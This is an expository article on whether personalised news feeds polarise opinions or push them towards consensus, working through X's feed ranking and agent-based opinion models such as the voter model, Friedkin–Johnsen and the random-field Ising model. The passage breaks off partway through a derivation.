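# Do personalised information feeds drive opinion polarisation or consensus? Agent-based models and the evidence

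## What personalised feeds are and how opinion models represent them

A personalised feed is a stream of news, posts or videos that an online service assembles separately for each user. Two people who open the same app at the same moment see different items, partly because they follow different accounts and have clicked on different things before. People form opinions from this material and also from one another, so the effect of personalised feeds on a whole population is not obvious. Feeds might split the population into opposed camps, or conversation between people might keep opinions together whatever each person reads. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models and simulations, and separately with measurements and experiments on real platforms.

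### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The idea of a personalised feed is older than the technology. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined a newspaper containing only what one reader wanted, which he called The Daily Me. He liked the prospect, and in the same passage he described a Daily Us for Sunday afternoons, full of things the reader had not asked for, and a knob for turning personalisation up and down. Elon University keeps the passage in a database of early predictions about the internet.

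The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Democracy and the Internet* (2001) that a democracy needs people to encounter material they did not choose and to have some experiences in common, and that readers who filter for themselves risk losing both. He based much of his argument on group polarisation, the finding that people who already lean one way lean further that way after discussing the matter among themselves. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, blamed software rather than readers. He defined his term, the filter bubble, as "the personal universe of information that you live in online" in The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), an interview from the day his book came out.

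The worry about personalised feeds combines a claim about exposure (feeds differ widely between people) with a claim about influence (people with different feeds end up with opposed opinions). Opinions could still converge even if exposure differed widely. Pariser mostly argued about exposure. Sunstein's group polarisation is a claim about how like-minded people influence each other in conversation, with or without an algorithm.

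### How a feed algorithm ranks posts

A feed algorithm selects items for a user and puts them in order. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes the older chronological feed as showing posts from the accounts a user followed, with the most recent at the top. A chronological feed is also personal, since people follow different accounts, but its order does not depend on what the user clicks on.

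The social network X (formerly Twitter) published the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), so in this case the steps are public. In the description that X (2026) gives, the system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the whole platform, where it looks for posts similar to the user's record of past activity. It drops duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then reads the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions, among them liking it, replying to it, lingering on it and blocking its author. The score of a post is a weighted sum:

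score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

A post's score gives positive weight to likes and shares and negative weight to blocks, mutes and reports. The feed makes a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, and then shows the user the posts with the highest scores.

This formula has no term for political opinion. A user's politics enter the ranking through the record of their activity on the platform, which may reflect their opinions closely or hardly at all. This design is common. Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, examined an earlier release of X's code and found an engagement-prediction system of the kind most major platforms use.

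### Agents, signals and one update rule

An agent-based model simulates a population. Each agent stands for one person, holds an opinion, and changes it by a rule the modeller states in advance. The modeller sets the starting opinions, lets the agents interact many times, and looks at the resulting pattern. Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues (2016) review such models in *Opinion dynamics*. They sort them by whether opinions are discrete (yes or no, written +1 and −1) or continuous (any number on a scale), and by whether agents hear only each other or also receive outside information. They also complain that hardly anyone had checked the models against real data.

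For continuous opinions, a single rule captures how people and media combine:

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − w) · Pᵢ(t) + w · sᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of agent i at time t, Pᵢ(t) is the average of the opinions that agent i takes into account, and sᵢ(t) is the signal, the outside information that reaches agent i. The outside weight w, written λ in several papers, lies between 0 and 1. If w is 0.25, Pᵢ(t) is +0.4 and sᵢ(t) is −0.6, the new opinion is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × (−0.6) = +0.15. For yes-or-no opinions, which cannot move by fractions, w is a probability. The agent adopts the opinion in its signal with probability w and otherwise copies another agent.

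A common signal is the same for every agent, like a single national news broadcast, while a personal signal reaches only one agent. The signal spread σ is the standard deviation of the signals across the population, so it is zero when the signal is common.

Personal signals also differ in how they change over time. A fixed signal never changes, as when someone reads the same partisan newsletter for life. In models with fixed signals, the outcome depends on σ and w. A random signal is drawn afresh at every step, so an agent may hear one side today and the other tomorrow. A learning signal depends on the agent's own past opinions, so an agent that has mostly said yes receives mostly yes. This creates a feedback loop, and population size affects its outcome. An engagement-ranked feed like X's most closely resembles a learning signal, although it learns from clicks, which only roughly reflect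 opinion.

The rule also simplifies by treating outside information and other people as separate sources, although other people write most of the posts on a social network. When a feed mainly chooses which acquaintances a user hears from, Pᵢ rather than sᵢ represents the personalisation.

### Two models without any feed

Two old models serve as baselines for what the agents do without a signal (w = 0). Both contain only assimilation, in which an agent moves towards the opinions of others.

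In the first, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, every agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around it, usually including its own. Suppose three agents start with opinions of +0.9, +0.1 and −0.4, and each puts half the weight on its own opinion and a quarter on each of the others. After one round, their opinions are +0.375, +0.175 and +0.05. The gap between the highest and the lowest has shrunk from 1.3 to 0.325, a quarter of its previous size. It shrinks by the same factor in every later round, so all three opinions converge to +0.2.

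The general argument is similar. An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers being averaged, so the highest opinion never rises and the lowest never falls. If the network is connected, meaning that influence can travel from any agent to any other, directly or through intermediaries, then after some number of rounds k every agent's opinion includes at least a small share ε of every other agent's opinion from k rounds earlier. This pulls the highest and lowest opinions toward each other, so the gap between them shrinks to at most 1 − 2ε times its earlier size. As this repeats every k rounds, the gap approaches zero.

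The one exception is two agents at +1 and −1 who each adopt the other's opinion outright, and so swap opinions forever. On a connected network, this cannot happen if at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion.

Models in which agents only average their opinions cannot produce Sunstein's group polarisation, because a like-minded group never ends up more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start. To reproduce the effect he warned about, a model also needs reinforcement, in which agreement makes agents more extreme.

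In the voter model, each agent holds a yes-or-no opinion. Redner (2018), in *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, describes picking an agent at random, having it adopt the opinion of a random neighbour, and repeating this until everyone agrees. On any finite connected network, the agents must eventually agree. From every mixed state, there is a nonzero chance that a series of copies will lead to unanimity, and because the steps can repeat without limit, such a series eventually occurs. Unanimity is then permanent because no agent has a neighbour with a different opinion to copy.

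The time this takes is easiest to understand on a complete graph, where every agent can influence every other. Let ρ be the share of agents at +1. The share rises by one agent when a −1 agent copies a +1 agent, which has probability (1 − ρ)ρ. It falls by the same amount when a +1 agent copies a −1 agent, which has probability ρ(1 − ρ). These probabilities are equal, so the majority exerts no net pull, and Redner (2017) notes in *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* that only random fluctuation is left. The average of ρ over many runs therefore never changes. If 70% of the agents start at +1, all agents end at +1 in 70% of the runs.

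From an even split, the number of +1 agents has to wander N/2 places before it hits either end, and a random walk needs a number of steps on the order of the distance squared. That makes about N² single updates, or N rounds if a round is N updates. The exact calculation starts from the condition that the expected remaining time at ρ equals the duration of one update plus the expected remaining time after it. For large N this becomes ρ(1 − ρ)T″ = −N, with T = 0 at both ends, and the solution is

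T(ρ) = −N [(1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) + ρ ln ρ]

which gives N ln 2, or about 0.69 N rounds, from an even split. For ten people that is about seven rounds. For a million it is 693,000, and if each person updated once a day, it would take about 1,900 years. The guarantee of consensus is correct and, for a large population, of little practical meaning. It also suggests why a small outside weight could change the result: in a big population there is hardly any force for it to overcome.

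The network also affects how long consensus takes. On networks where a few agents have very many connections, those agents sway the rest, and the population behaves like a much smaller one. Redner reports a single run in which 200,000 agents on such a network reached consensus after 1,742 rounds. For the same number of agents starting from an even split, the formula for the complete graph gives roughly 139,000 rounds, though Redner's run began with the well-connected agents on one side and all the others on the opposite side.

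Disagreement eventually dies out in both baseline models, so lasting disagreement has to come from something the modeller adds. That could be a personal signal, but Redner lists other possibilities, including stubborn agents and partisanship, and several of them also prevent consensus. A model in which feeds polarise a population therefore shows that feeds could be enough to cause polarisation under its assumptions, but not that they are responsible for the polarisation people observe.

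### Measuring disagreement

Consensus means that all agents hold the same opinion, or nearly the same where opinions are continuous. Polarisation means that the population has split into two lasting camps with opposed opinions. Fragmentation means a split into several clusters, which need not be opposed or extreme. The word "lasting" matters in the definition of polarisation because a voter model of a million agents looks evenly divided for centuries, although nothing keeps the two sides apart.

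Many studies measure polarisation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean opinion. This works for yes-or-no opinions coded as +1 and −1, because the variance is then 1 − m², where m is the mean opinion, and depends only on how even the split is. For continuous opinions, the variance can be badly misleading. Here are four groups of ten people on a scale from −10 to +10, each with a mean of 0.

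| Pattern | Opinions | Variance | Mean gap between two people | Esteban–Ray index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps | five at −3, five at +3 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.50 |
| Three clusters | four at −3, five at +1, one at +7 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| Lone dissenter | nine at +1, one at −9 | 9 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Neutral majority | six at 0, one each at −6, −3, +3, +6 | 9 | 3.0 | 0.84 |

All four groups have the same variance, but only the first is polarised in the sense above. The mean gap, which is the expected distance between the opinions of two people drawn at random, distinguishes the first group only slightly better. The last column uses a measure from the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray. It adds up pᵢ^(1+α) · pⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of opinions, where pᵢ is the share of people who hold opinion xᵢ. With α = 0, this is the mean gap. Any α above 0 gives extra weight to large groups of people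 who share an opinion. The table uses α = 1, without the usual rescaling.

The index clearly ranks the group with two camps as the most polarised, but other rankings can depend on α, which researchers must choose. The group with a lone dissenter counts as less polarised than the one with a neutral majority at α = 0, but slightly more polarised at α = 1. *Opinion dynamics*, a recent review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), finds that most researchers treat full agreement as the minimum of polarisation and two equal groups at opposite extremes as the maximum. There is no standard ranking for the distributions in between, so two papers that both report "more polarisation" may be describing different changes.

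Affective polarisation, which is distinct from opinion polarisation, is dislike of the other political side. Researchers usually measure it as the gap between how people rate their own party and the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Gauthier and colleagues, for instance, had American users of X rate Democrats and Republicans on these "feeling thermometers". People can agree on most policies and still detest each other's party. The models described here have no variable for dislike, so an experiment that finds no change in affective polarisation does little to test their predictions about opinions.

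## Fixed personal signals: the effect of their spread and weight

DeGroot averaging ends in agreement because nothing keeps an agent away from the average. A fixed personal signal does. On a complete graph, with x̄ for the mean opinion of all agents and a signal sᵢ that never changes, the update rule becomes

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − w) · x̄(t) + w · sᵢ

This is a simple case of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) uses a version in which each person has a fixed innate opinion, the view they would hold without any contact with others. In every round, the person averages that innate opinion, which has weight 1, with their contacts' current opinions. Someone whose contacts have a total weight of 4 therefore has w = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

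The equation is the same whether sᵢ stands for an innate opinion or a feed, so the lasting differences in opinion it predicts could come from either upbringing or personalised news.

### Averaging narrows differences but keeps them

To find where the opinions settle, average both sides of the rule over all agents:

x̄(t+1) = (1 − w) · x̄(t) + w · s̄

The distance between the mean opinion x̄ and the mean signal s̄ shrinks by the factor 1 − w in every round, so x̄ approaches s̄. Putting s̄ in place of x̄ in the original rule gives the resting point:

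xᵢ = w · sᵢ + (1 − w) · s̄

Subtracting s̄ from both sides gives xᵢ − s̄ = w(sᵢ − s̄). Each agent's final opinion is w times as far from the mean as its signal, so the standard deviation of opinions is wσ.

If half the agents receive a signal of +1, the other half −1, and w is 0.2, the opinions settle at +0.2 and −0.2. The two camps are only 0.4 apart, although their signals are 2 apart. If 70% receive +1 instead, the mean signal is 0.4 and the opinions settle at +0.52 and +0.12. The camps are still 0.4 apart, but both opinions are now positive, so the population no longer counts as polarised.

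The resting point is a linear function of the signal, so the distribution of opinions has the same shape as the distribution of signals, only narrower. If the signals have a single central peak, so do the opinions, and two camps appear only if the signals already form two groups.

The spread does not depend on the population size, N, unless agents leave themselves out of the average. It is then wσ(N − 1)/(N − w), which for w = 0.2 is 8% below wσ with ten agents and less than 0.1% below with a thousand.

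If every signal shifts by the same amount b, the mean signal also shifts by b. Every opinion then eventually shifts by b, because wb + (1 − w)b = b, and the spread does not change. The outside weight w affects only how long this takes. The mean opinion covers 90% of the distance in about ten rounds when w is 0.2 and in about 230 rounds when w is 0.01. Conversation therefore reduces the effect of differences between people's feeds, but not the effect of a bias that all feeds share. If a platform replaced a single broadcast for everyone with personal signals of the same average, the mean opinion would stay the same and the spread would rise from zero to wσ.

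In Chitra and Musco's version, the mean opinion still equals the mean signal on other networks, provided that any two people influence each other equally strongly. In *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Out, Tu and colleagues (2024) studied how outside sources affect that mean. They added two media sources, one a fixed percentage above the average innate opinion and one the same percentage below it, and connected every person to one of them. On networks where everyone has the same number of contacts, two equally influential sources leave the sum of all opinions unchanged. An imbalance between the sources shifts the average, and the shift compounds if they repeatedly reposition themselves around the new average. In simulations on such networks, giving one source a single extra follower eventually brought almost all opinions to an extreme.

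### Two groups that mostly hear their own side

Now divide the population into two equal groups, A and B, and let each agent take a share h of its social input from its own side and 1 − h from the other. Even mixing corresponds to h = 0.5. If a and b are the groups' average opinions and s_A and s_B their average signals, the resting point satisfies

a = (1 − w)[h·a + (1 − h)·b] + w·s_A

b = (1 − w)[h·b + (1 − h)·a] + w·s_B

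Subtract the lower equation from the upper one, and write d for the gap between the opinions, a − b, and D for the gap between the signals, s_A − s_B. The result is d = (1 − w)(2h − 1)d + wD, and therefore

d = wD / [1 − (1 − w)(2h − 1)]

With even mixing, this gives d = wD, as before. With no contact between the groups (h = 1), it gives d = D, so each group converges on the average of its own news. With w = 0.2 and h = 0.9, the opinion gap is 0.2D/0.36, or about 0.56D. Getting ten per cent of social input from the other group therefore removes almost half the gap found with no contact, but the gap is still nearly three times as wide as under even mixing.

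| Outside weight w | h = 0.5 | h = 0.7 | h = 0.9 | h = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The table gives the opinion gap as a fraction of the signal gap. Segregation widens the opinion gap most when the outside weight is small. Going from even mixing to h = 0.99 multiplies the gap by more than fourteen at w = 0.05, but less than doubles it at w = 0.5. If the two groups receive the same signals on average, D is zero and segregation creates no gap. The formula also assumes that the signals of a whole group change together. This affects any comparison with data, because an experiment that alters the feeds of a few scattered users would shift each user's opinion by only about w times the change in their signal.

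Segregation can also produce two distinct camps of opinion from overlapping signals, provided the signals differ on average between groups that seldom talk to each other. All members of a group hear the same social mix, so their opinions differ from the group's average by only w times as much as their signals do. At w = 0.2 and h = 0.9, differences within a group shrink to 20% and the gap between the groups to 56%. Suppose the signals in each group are normally distributed and the two averages lie one within-group standard deviation apart. The combined signals then have a single peak, since two equal normal curves show separate peaks only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. The average opinions of the two groups, however, lie 2.8 within-group standard deviations of opinion apart, so the combined opinions have two peaks.

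Chitra and Musco solved a version of this case in which the groups' innate opinions are +1 and −1. If each person has c contacts on the other side, the opinions settle at ±1/(2c + 1), however many contacts people have on their own side. Chitra and Musco call this highly counterintuitive, but it follows from the gap formula. Another like-minded contact raises h, which widens the gap. It also lowers w, which narrows the gap by the same amount, because the innate opinion keeps its weight of 1 while the total weight of other people grows. The effects cancel only because the innate opinion's weight is fixed in this way. If people instead gave their feeds a constant share of their attention, however many contacts they had, more like-minded contacts would widen the gap.

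The number of contacts people have on the other side strongly affects how far apart opinions lie. On a scale from −1 to +1, the gap is 0.10 with ten such contacts per person and 0.18 with five. Chitra and Musco call this state a fragile consensus and prove that it also holds, up to constant factors, in large random networks with two communities.

### Yes-or-no opinions have a threshold

Many decisions do not allow a compromise. Suppose each agent weighs its signal against the mean opinion m of the population and says yes (+1) if the total is positive and no (−1) if it is negative:

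xᵢ = sign[(1 − w) · m + w · sᵢ]

Here w is a share of the total influence, as in averaging, not the probability of adopting the signal's opinion. Physicists call this rule the random-field Ising model. It originally described magnets, where each atom tends to align with the others while local irregularities push it one way or the other. In *Sociophysics*, a review of his own models, Galam (2008) recounts how he and the social psychologist Serge Moscovici adapted it to explain why groups often settle on an extreme decision when an average one is available. Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, used the rule to model gradual changes in public behaviour. Their agents respond to a fixed personal inclination, public information that affects everybody equally, and what others do.

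Let the signals follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An agent says yes if its signal is greater than −(1 − w)m/w. The share of agents for whom this is true is Φ((1 − w)m/(wσ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean opinion is twice that share minus one, and it has to equal the m that the agents were responding to. Written with the error function, erf(z/√2) = 2Φ(z) − 1, the condition is

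m = erf( (1 − w)m / (wσ√2) )

An even split, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. The open question is whether the split survives a small accidental majority. Near zero, erf(z) is about 2z/√π, so a small majority m becomes, one round later,

m · √(2/π) · (1 − w)/(wσ)

If the factor multiplying m is below 1, the majority dies out. If it is above 1, the majority grows until the curve of the error function flattens and stops it. The boundary lies at

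wσ/(1 − w) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

*Hysteresis and Avalanches in the Random Field Ising Model* gives the same value for magnets in which every atom interacts with every other. With σ = 1, the boundary is at w ≈ 0.44.

| Outside weight w (σ = 1) | Final majority |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 99% |
| 0.40 | 86% |
| 0.42 | 78% |
| 0.44 | 62% |
| 0.45 and above | 50% (even split) |

When personal signals make up 40% of the influence on each agent, and favour yes for half the population and no for the other half, 86% of agents still take the same side. Increasing the signals' weight by a few more percentage points eliminates this majority. Widening their spread has the same effect, so the threshold weight w falls to about 0.29 when the spread σ is 2 and rises to about 0.61 when σ is 0.5. Michard and Bouchaud likewise conclude that a diverse population is less prone to "collective frenzy" than a homogeneous one.

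Above the threshold, the population meets the definition of polarisation, since each agent follows its own signal and the two sides never change. This is partly because the scale allows only yes or no. Signals of +0.01 and −0.01 are almost identical, but they put two agents on opposite sides. With the same signals, averaging would produce a single cluster of mostly moderate opinions. A survey that only asks people whether they support or oppose a policy could therefore show an even split where a finer scale would show a broad middle.

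The value 0.80 also depends on the signals being normally distributed. If half of them are at +1 and half at −1, the standard deviation is still 1, but an even split survives at w = 0.2, far below 0.44, because no agent is close enough to neutral for a small majority to tip it. An initial majority wins over the other side only if (1 − w)|m| exceeds w, which at w = 0.2 requires more than 62.5% of the population. For any symmetric distribution, the even split gives way when 2(1 − w)f(0)/w exceeds 1, where f(0) is the density of signals at the neutral point. In this model, therefore, a population is more likely to move from an even split towards consensus when more people receive news that is close to neutral.

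In *Rational Group Decision Making*, Galam analysed two equal and opposite biases using a different rule, under which the group adopts the arrangement with the least total conflict. If the members' influence on each other outweighs their biases, they all end up on one side, and chance determines which. Otherwise each half keeps its own view. Galam follows social psychology in calling the one-sided outcome "polarization", although in the terms used here it is consensus.

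### Majorities that outlast the signals behind them

Below the threshold, an established majority can persist after most of the signals have turned against it. With σ = 1 and w = 0.3, for example, if nearly everyone says yes and all the signals then drift gradually towards no, the yes majority holds until the mean signal reaches about −0.60. Just before that point, 73% of the agents receive signals that favour no, but 87% still say yes. A slight further drift sets off a cascade that leaves more than 99% saying no. The mean signal then has to rise to +0.60 to bring the population back. A shared bias in the news moves averaging agents smoothly, but it may have almost no visible effect on yes-or-no opinions for a long time and then a very large one.

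Dahmen and Sethna, in *Hysteresis, Avalanches, and Disorder Induced Critical Scaling*, describe a physical counterpart in thin films of the metal gadolinium. Heating made the films more regular. As an outside magnetic field changed, the magnetisation of irregular films changed smoothly, while that of regular films jumped.

Michard and Bouchaud looked for signs of the same mechanism in falling birth rates in twelve European countries, the spread of mobile phones in five, and the end of applause at concerts in a Paris studio. In each case they measured how fast the change was at its peak and how long the peak lasted. If people decided independently, a peak that lasted half as long would be twice as fast. Near the threshold, the model predicts it would be only about 1.6 times as fast, because peak speed varies with duration to the power −2/3. The fitted exponents were between −0.62 and −0.71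 for all three kinds of data. In two of 17 usable recordings, the applause stopped almost at once, as the model predicts for strong imitation.

This is decent evidence that imitation speeds up collective changes, though Michard and Bouchaud concede that the data are noisy and that no single case is especially impressive. They did not measure anyone's personal inclinations, so the tests do not show where any real population lies relative to the threshold. None of the three cases involves news or political opinion.

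### What population size changes

The threshold does not depend on N. Ten thousand agents and ten million agents with the same σ and w have the same final majority. But N affects which side wins and how long that takes. If all agents begin by following their own signals, the initial majority arises by chance and is typically around 1/√N, which is 0.1 for a hundred agents and 0.001 for a million. At w = 0.3 and σ = 1, a small majority grows by a factor of 1.86 per round, so a hundred agents take about four rounds to become largely one-sided and a million take about eleven. The time grows only with the logarithm of N, rather than with N as in the voter model, because agents here are drawn toward the majority.

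Two effects of population size matter in small groups but not among the users of a large platform. *Disorder-Induced Critical Phenomena in Hysteresis* reports simulations on grids, where each element interacts only with those nearby. In small grids, system-wide changes occur at a somewhat wider spread than the theoretical threshold, and the difference disappears as the grid grows. In Galam's formula, the pull of the group on each member is proportional to N/(N − 1) if the number of discussion partners stays constant. This factor falls from 2 for a pair to almost 1 for a crowd, so a growing committee can go back from a one-sided decision to a divided one.

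### Two opposed news sources

In the models above, agents respond to the average of the population. When they copy single individuals instead, as in the voter model, chance plays a larger part and the results again depend on the population size N. *Polarization and Consensus by Opposing External Sources* (Bhat and Redner, 2019) adds two news sources to the voter model, one always saying yes and the other always no. These signals are only partly personal, since everyone who follows a source receives the same message from it.

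Each source reaches a share ℓ of the voters. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, sets how much a source counts relative to one other voter: a voter who follows a source is p/(1 − p) times as likely to copy it as to copy any particular acquaintance. At p = 1/2 a source counts as much as one acquaintance, and at p = 2/3 as much as two. The combined strength of a source is

α = pℓ/(1 − p)

When the number of voters, N, is large, the average time until they all agree grows in proportion to N if α is below 1, as in the ordinary voter model. It grows as N ln N if α equals 1, and as N^α if α is above 1. By Bhat and Redner's formulas, a thousand voters who start evenly divided take about 4.5 times as long to agree at α = 1 as they would without news sources, and about 120 times as long at α = 2.

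The behaviour changes at α = 1 because the random wandering of the voter model, which ends in consensus, competes with the sources' pull back towards an even split. When most voters say yes, the source promoting no has more people left to convert. In the long run, the probability of finding a share x of yes voters is proportional to [x(1 − x)]^(α − 1). For α below 1, this expression is largest near x = 0 and x = 1, so the population is usually close to consensus. At α = 1, every share is equally likely. For α above 1, the most likely state is an even split. No consensus is permanent for any positive α, because the opposing source will eventually convert somebody. The shorter published version, *Nonuniversal opinion dynamics driven by opposing external influences* (Bhat and Redner, 2019), gives the time from consensus back to an even split as roughly N/α.

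The sources need little influence to do this. If all of a thousand voters follow both sources and each source counts as much as two acquaintances, α is 2, but the sources account for only four of every 1,003 choices of whom to copy, so the outside weight w is about 0.004. For small w, α is approximately wN/2, so the population changes from near-consensus to an even split when N exceeds about 2/w, which is 200 people if w is 0.01. Bhat and Redner's formula for α does not include N, but only because they fix the weight of a source relative to a single acquaintance, which makes the sources' share of all influence shrink as the population grows. If people instead give news a fixed share of their attention, a large enough population will always end up near an even split. Signals that adapt to an agent's past opinions also produce a critical population size, but through a different mechanism.

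When the two sources differ in strength, the smaller value of α determines how the consensus time grows with N. In simulations with strengths of 3/2 and 1/2, the time grew in proportion to N, as it would without any sources. With strengths of 3/2 and 2, it grew as N^(3/2).

Bhat and Redner call a population polarised when about half of it holds each opinion. On a complete graph, this does not imply two lasting camps, because the voters keep copying one another and individuals change sides all the time while the totals stay near one half. Lasting camps do appear in their other network, which has two groups of N voters with few links between them and one source attached to each. There the population spends most of its time near the state in which one group says yes and the other says no. If there are N^β links between the groups, the consensus time grows as N^(1 + α − β) for α above 1, so fewer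 links and stronger sources both prolong the division. In the segregated averaging model, too, outside sources did much more to keep the groups' opinions apart when the groups rarely heard each other.

### A common signal and a population that stops listening

De Domenico, Caccioli and Livan (2025), in *Peer influence breaks ergodicity in an opinion dynamics model with external information*, studied the opposite extreme, in which everyone receives the same signal and σ is therefore zero. At each step the signal says yes with probability 0.6 and no otherwise. Each agent compares a payoff for the two answers:

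payoff of yes = γ · (share saying yes) + (1 − γ) · X

payoff of no = γ · (share saying no) − (1 − γ) · X

X is +1 for a yes signal and −1 for a no signal, and γ is the social weight. The agents then choose at random, with a strong preference for the answer with the higher payoff. The parameter β sets the strength of that preference. It was 100 in the main simulations, which makes mistakes rare unless the payoffs are nearly equal.

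With 500 agents and 3,000 steps, the outcome changed at γ = 0.69. Below that value, the whole population switched back and forth with the signal and said yes about 60% of the time. Above it, the agents became trapped in one opinion, which differed from run to run.

If everyone says no and the signal says yes, the payoff of yes is 1 − γ and the payoff of no is γ − (1 − γ), so yes is better only if γ is below 2/3. Occasional random choices let a population leave this consensus at values of γ slightly above 2/3, which explains the figure of 0.69. These weights are not directly comparable with w, because the signal enters the payoffs with twice the range of the social term. On the scale of the sign rule, γ = 2/3 corresponds to w = 1/2, where a unanimous population and the signal have equal influence.

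In another set of runs, the agents responded to the average of the last 200 signals, and the threshold fell to 0.37. The average is a much more reliable guide than a single signal to which option is favoured, but it is also much weaker, so the agents were easier to trap. It lies near 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, whereas a single signal is always +1 or −1. A constant signal of 0.2 could overturn a unanimous no only for γ below about 0.29, but the average fluctuates, and its occasional high values allow some populations to escape at social weights up to about 0.37.

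The thresholds were similar on random networks with ten contacts per agent, at 0.71 without memory and 0.33 with it. But at β = 1, when agents often choose the answer with the lower payoff, De Domenico and colleagues found that the signal's effect weakened gradually as γ rose, with no sharp transition. Any real-world threshold would therefore depend on how consistently people act on small advantages, which is hard to measure.

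At high β, the population stays together on both sides of the threshold. It either moves with the common signal or ignores it, and when it ignores the signal, it may hold the opinion that the signal mostly contradicts. The population therefore does not split into opposed camps when the common signal is weak, but it may not reach an informed consensus even when the signal is strong.

That conclusion holds only if agents never move away from a message. Sîrbu, Loreto and colleagues (2013) allowed for repulsion in *Cohesion, consensus and extreme information in opinion dynamics*. Each of their 2,000 agents had a set of probabilities for choosing among several options, such as parties or telephone companies. The less an agent's probabilities resembled those of another agent or an outside source, the more likely it was to shift away. When agents consulted a common source in half of all steps, and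 the source promoted only one of five options, the population broke into several clusters, even if it had started out fairly united. A source that spread its support over several options favoured consensus. When agents consulted the source in only 1% of steps, a united population stayed together and moved away from an extreme message. With repulsion, then, a population can fragment without personalisation, even when everyone receives the same broadcast.

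## Signals that learn from past opinions: why population size matters

Unlike a fixed signal, a feed that ranks posts by a user's past activity changes with the opinions that user expresses. De Marzo, Zaccaria and Castellano (2020), in *Emergence of polarization in a voter model with personalized information*, added this feedback to the voter model. Their agents start with random opinions and with signals that favour neither side, and each signal gradually learns to repeat the opinion its agent has expressed most often. Whether the population agrees or splits then depends on its size, and the critical size falls steeply as the outside weight, the share of updates that follow the signal, rises. If the signals learn quickly, the critical size is about 810,000 agents when a tenth of updates follow the signal and only 16 when half do.

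### The rule, one update at a time

The N agents form a complete graph, and each holds the opinion +1 (yes) or −1 (no). The simulation repeats three steps:

1. Pick an agent at random.
2. With probability 1 − w, the agent copies the opinion of another agent chosen at random. With probability w, it copies its own signal, which is either +1 or −1.
3. Multiply by c the odds that the agent's signal will repeat the opinion the agent now holds.

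Each agent updates once per round on average.

The odds of a yes signal start at 1 to 1. If c is 2 and the agent says yes, they rise to 2 to 1. A second yes makes them 4 to 1, and a no then brings them back to 2 to 1. Only the lead of one opinion over the other matters. Let n be the running sum of an agent's opinions, so that five yeses and three noes give n = 2. The odds of a yes signal are then cⁿ to 1, and its probability is

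P = cⁿ / (1 + cⁿ)

The parameter c sets how fast the signal learns. At c = 1.01, a lead of ten yeses raises the probability of a yes signal only to 52.5%, and a lead of a hundred raises it to 73%. At c = 100, a lead of one raises it to 99%.

The signal learns from the agent's opinion at every update, even when the agent only confirms the opinion it already had or copies one from another agent. The running sum gives an agent's first opinion as much weight as its latest.

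### Signals that never learn

At c = 1 the third step changes nothing, so each signal is still equally likely to favour either opinion. The model is then the noisy voter model. Starnini and colleagues list mathematically similar models of chemical reactions and of herding in financial markets.

As with two opposed news sources, random copying competes with a pull back towards an even split. To find out which effect wins, suppose k agents say no. In one round, the number of noes rises from k to k + 1 at an average rate of

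(N − k) · [(1 − w) · k/(N − 1) + w/2]

Each of the N − k yes agents updates about once per round. It turns to no either by copying one of the k noes among the other N − 1 agents or by tossing a no. By the same reasoning, the number of noes falls from k + 1 to k at a rate of

(k + 1) · [(1 − w) · (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) + w/2]

In the long run, the population must move from k to k + 1 as often as it moves back. If the two rates are equal for every k, it therefore spends equal time at every possible split. That happens when (1 − w)/(N − 1) equals w/2, since both rates then become (N − k)(k + 1)w/2. Solving for w gives

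w = 2/(N + 1)

or roughly 2/N. At this weight an agent is as likely to follow a yes toss as to copy any one acquaintance, so the coin acts like two extra members of the population, one who always says yes and one who always says no. Bhat and Redner's voters are in the same position when they all follow both news sources and each source counts as much as one acquaintance.

Below this threshold weight, the population spends most of its time near consensus. A unanimous population produces its first dissenter at a rate of wN/2 per round, and a lone dissenter rejoins the others at a rate close to 1, so unanimity is much more common than a single dissenter when wN/2 is well below 1. Above the threshold, an even split is the most likely state. For a thousand agents, the threshold is about 0.002, or one coin toss in every 500 updates. Starnini and colleagues show simulations of 500 agents on both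 sides of the threshold for that population size. When agents changed opinion spontaneously at a rate of 1/2,000, the population stayed close to one consensus or the other and occasionally switched. At a rate of 1/50, it hovered around an even split.

Here too, the even split is not polarisation, because individuals keep changing sides.

### The largest majority a divided population can have

Lasting camps require c above 1. Suppose the agents' histories have grown long enough that each signal almost always repeats the opinion its agent has held most often. Agents with a mostly positive history form the yes camp and the rest form the no camp. If the mean opinion of the population is m, the expected opinion of an agent after an update is

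yes camp: (1 − w)m + w

no camp: (1 − w)m − w

The no camp lasts only if its members go on saying no more often than yes, which requires (1 − w)m to be smaller than w. The same argument applies to the yes camp when m is negative. In a polarised state, therefore,

|m| < w/(1 − w)

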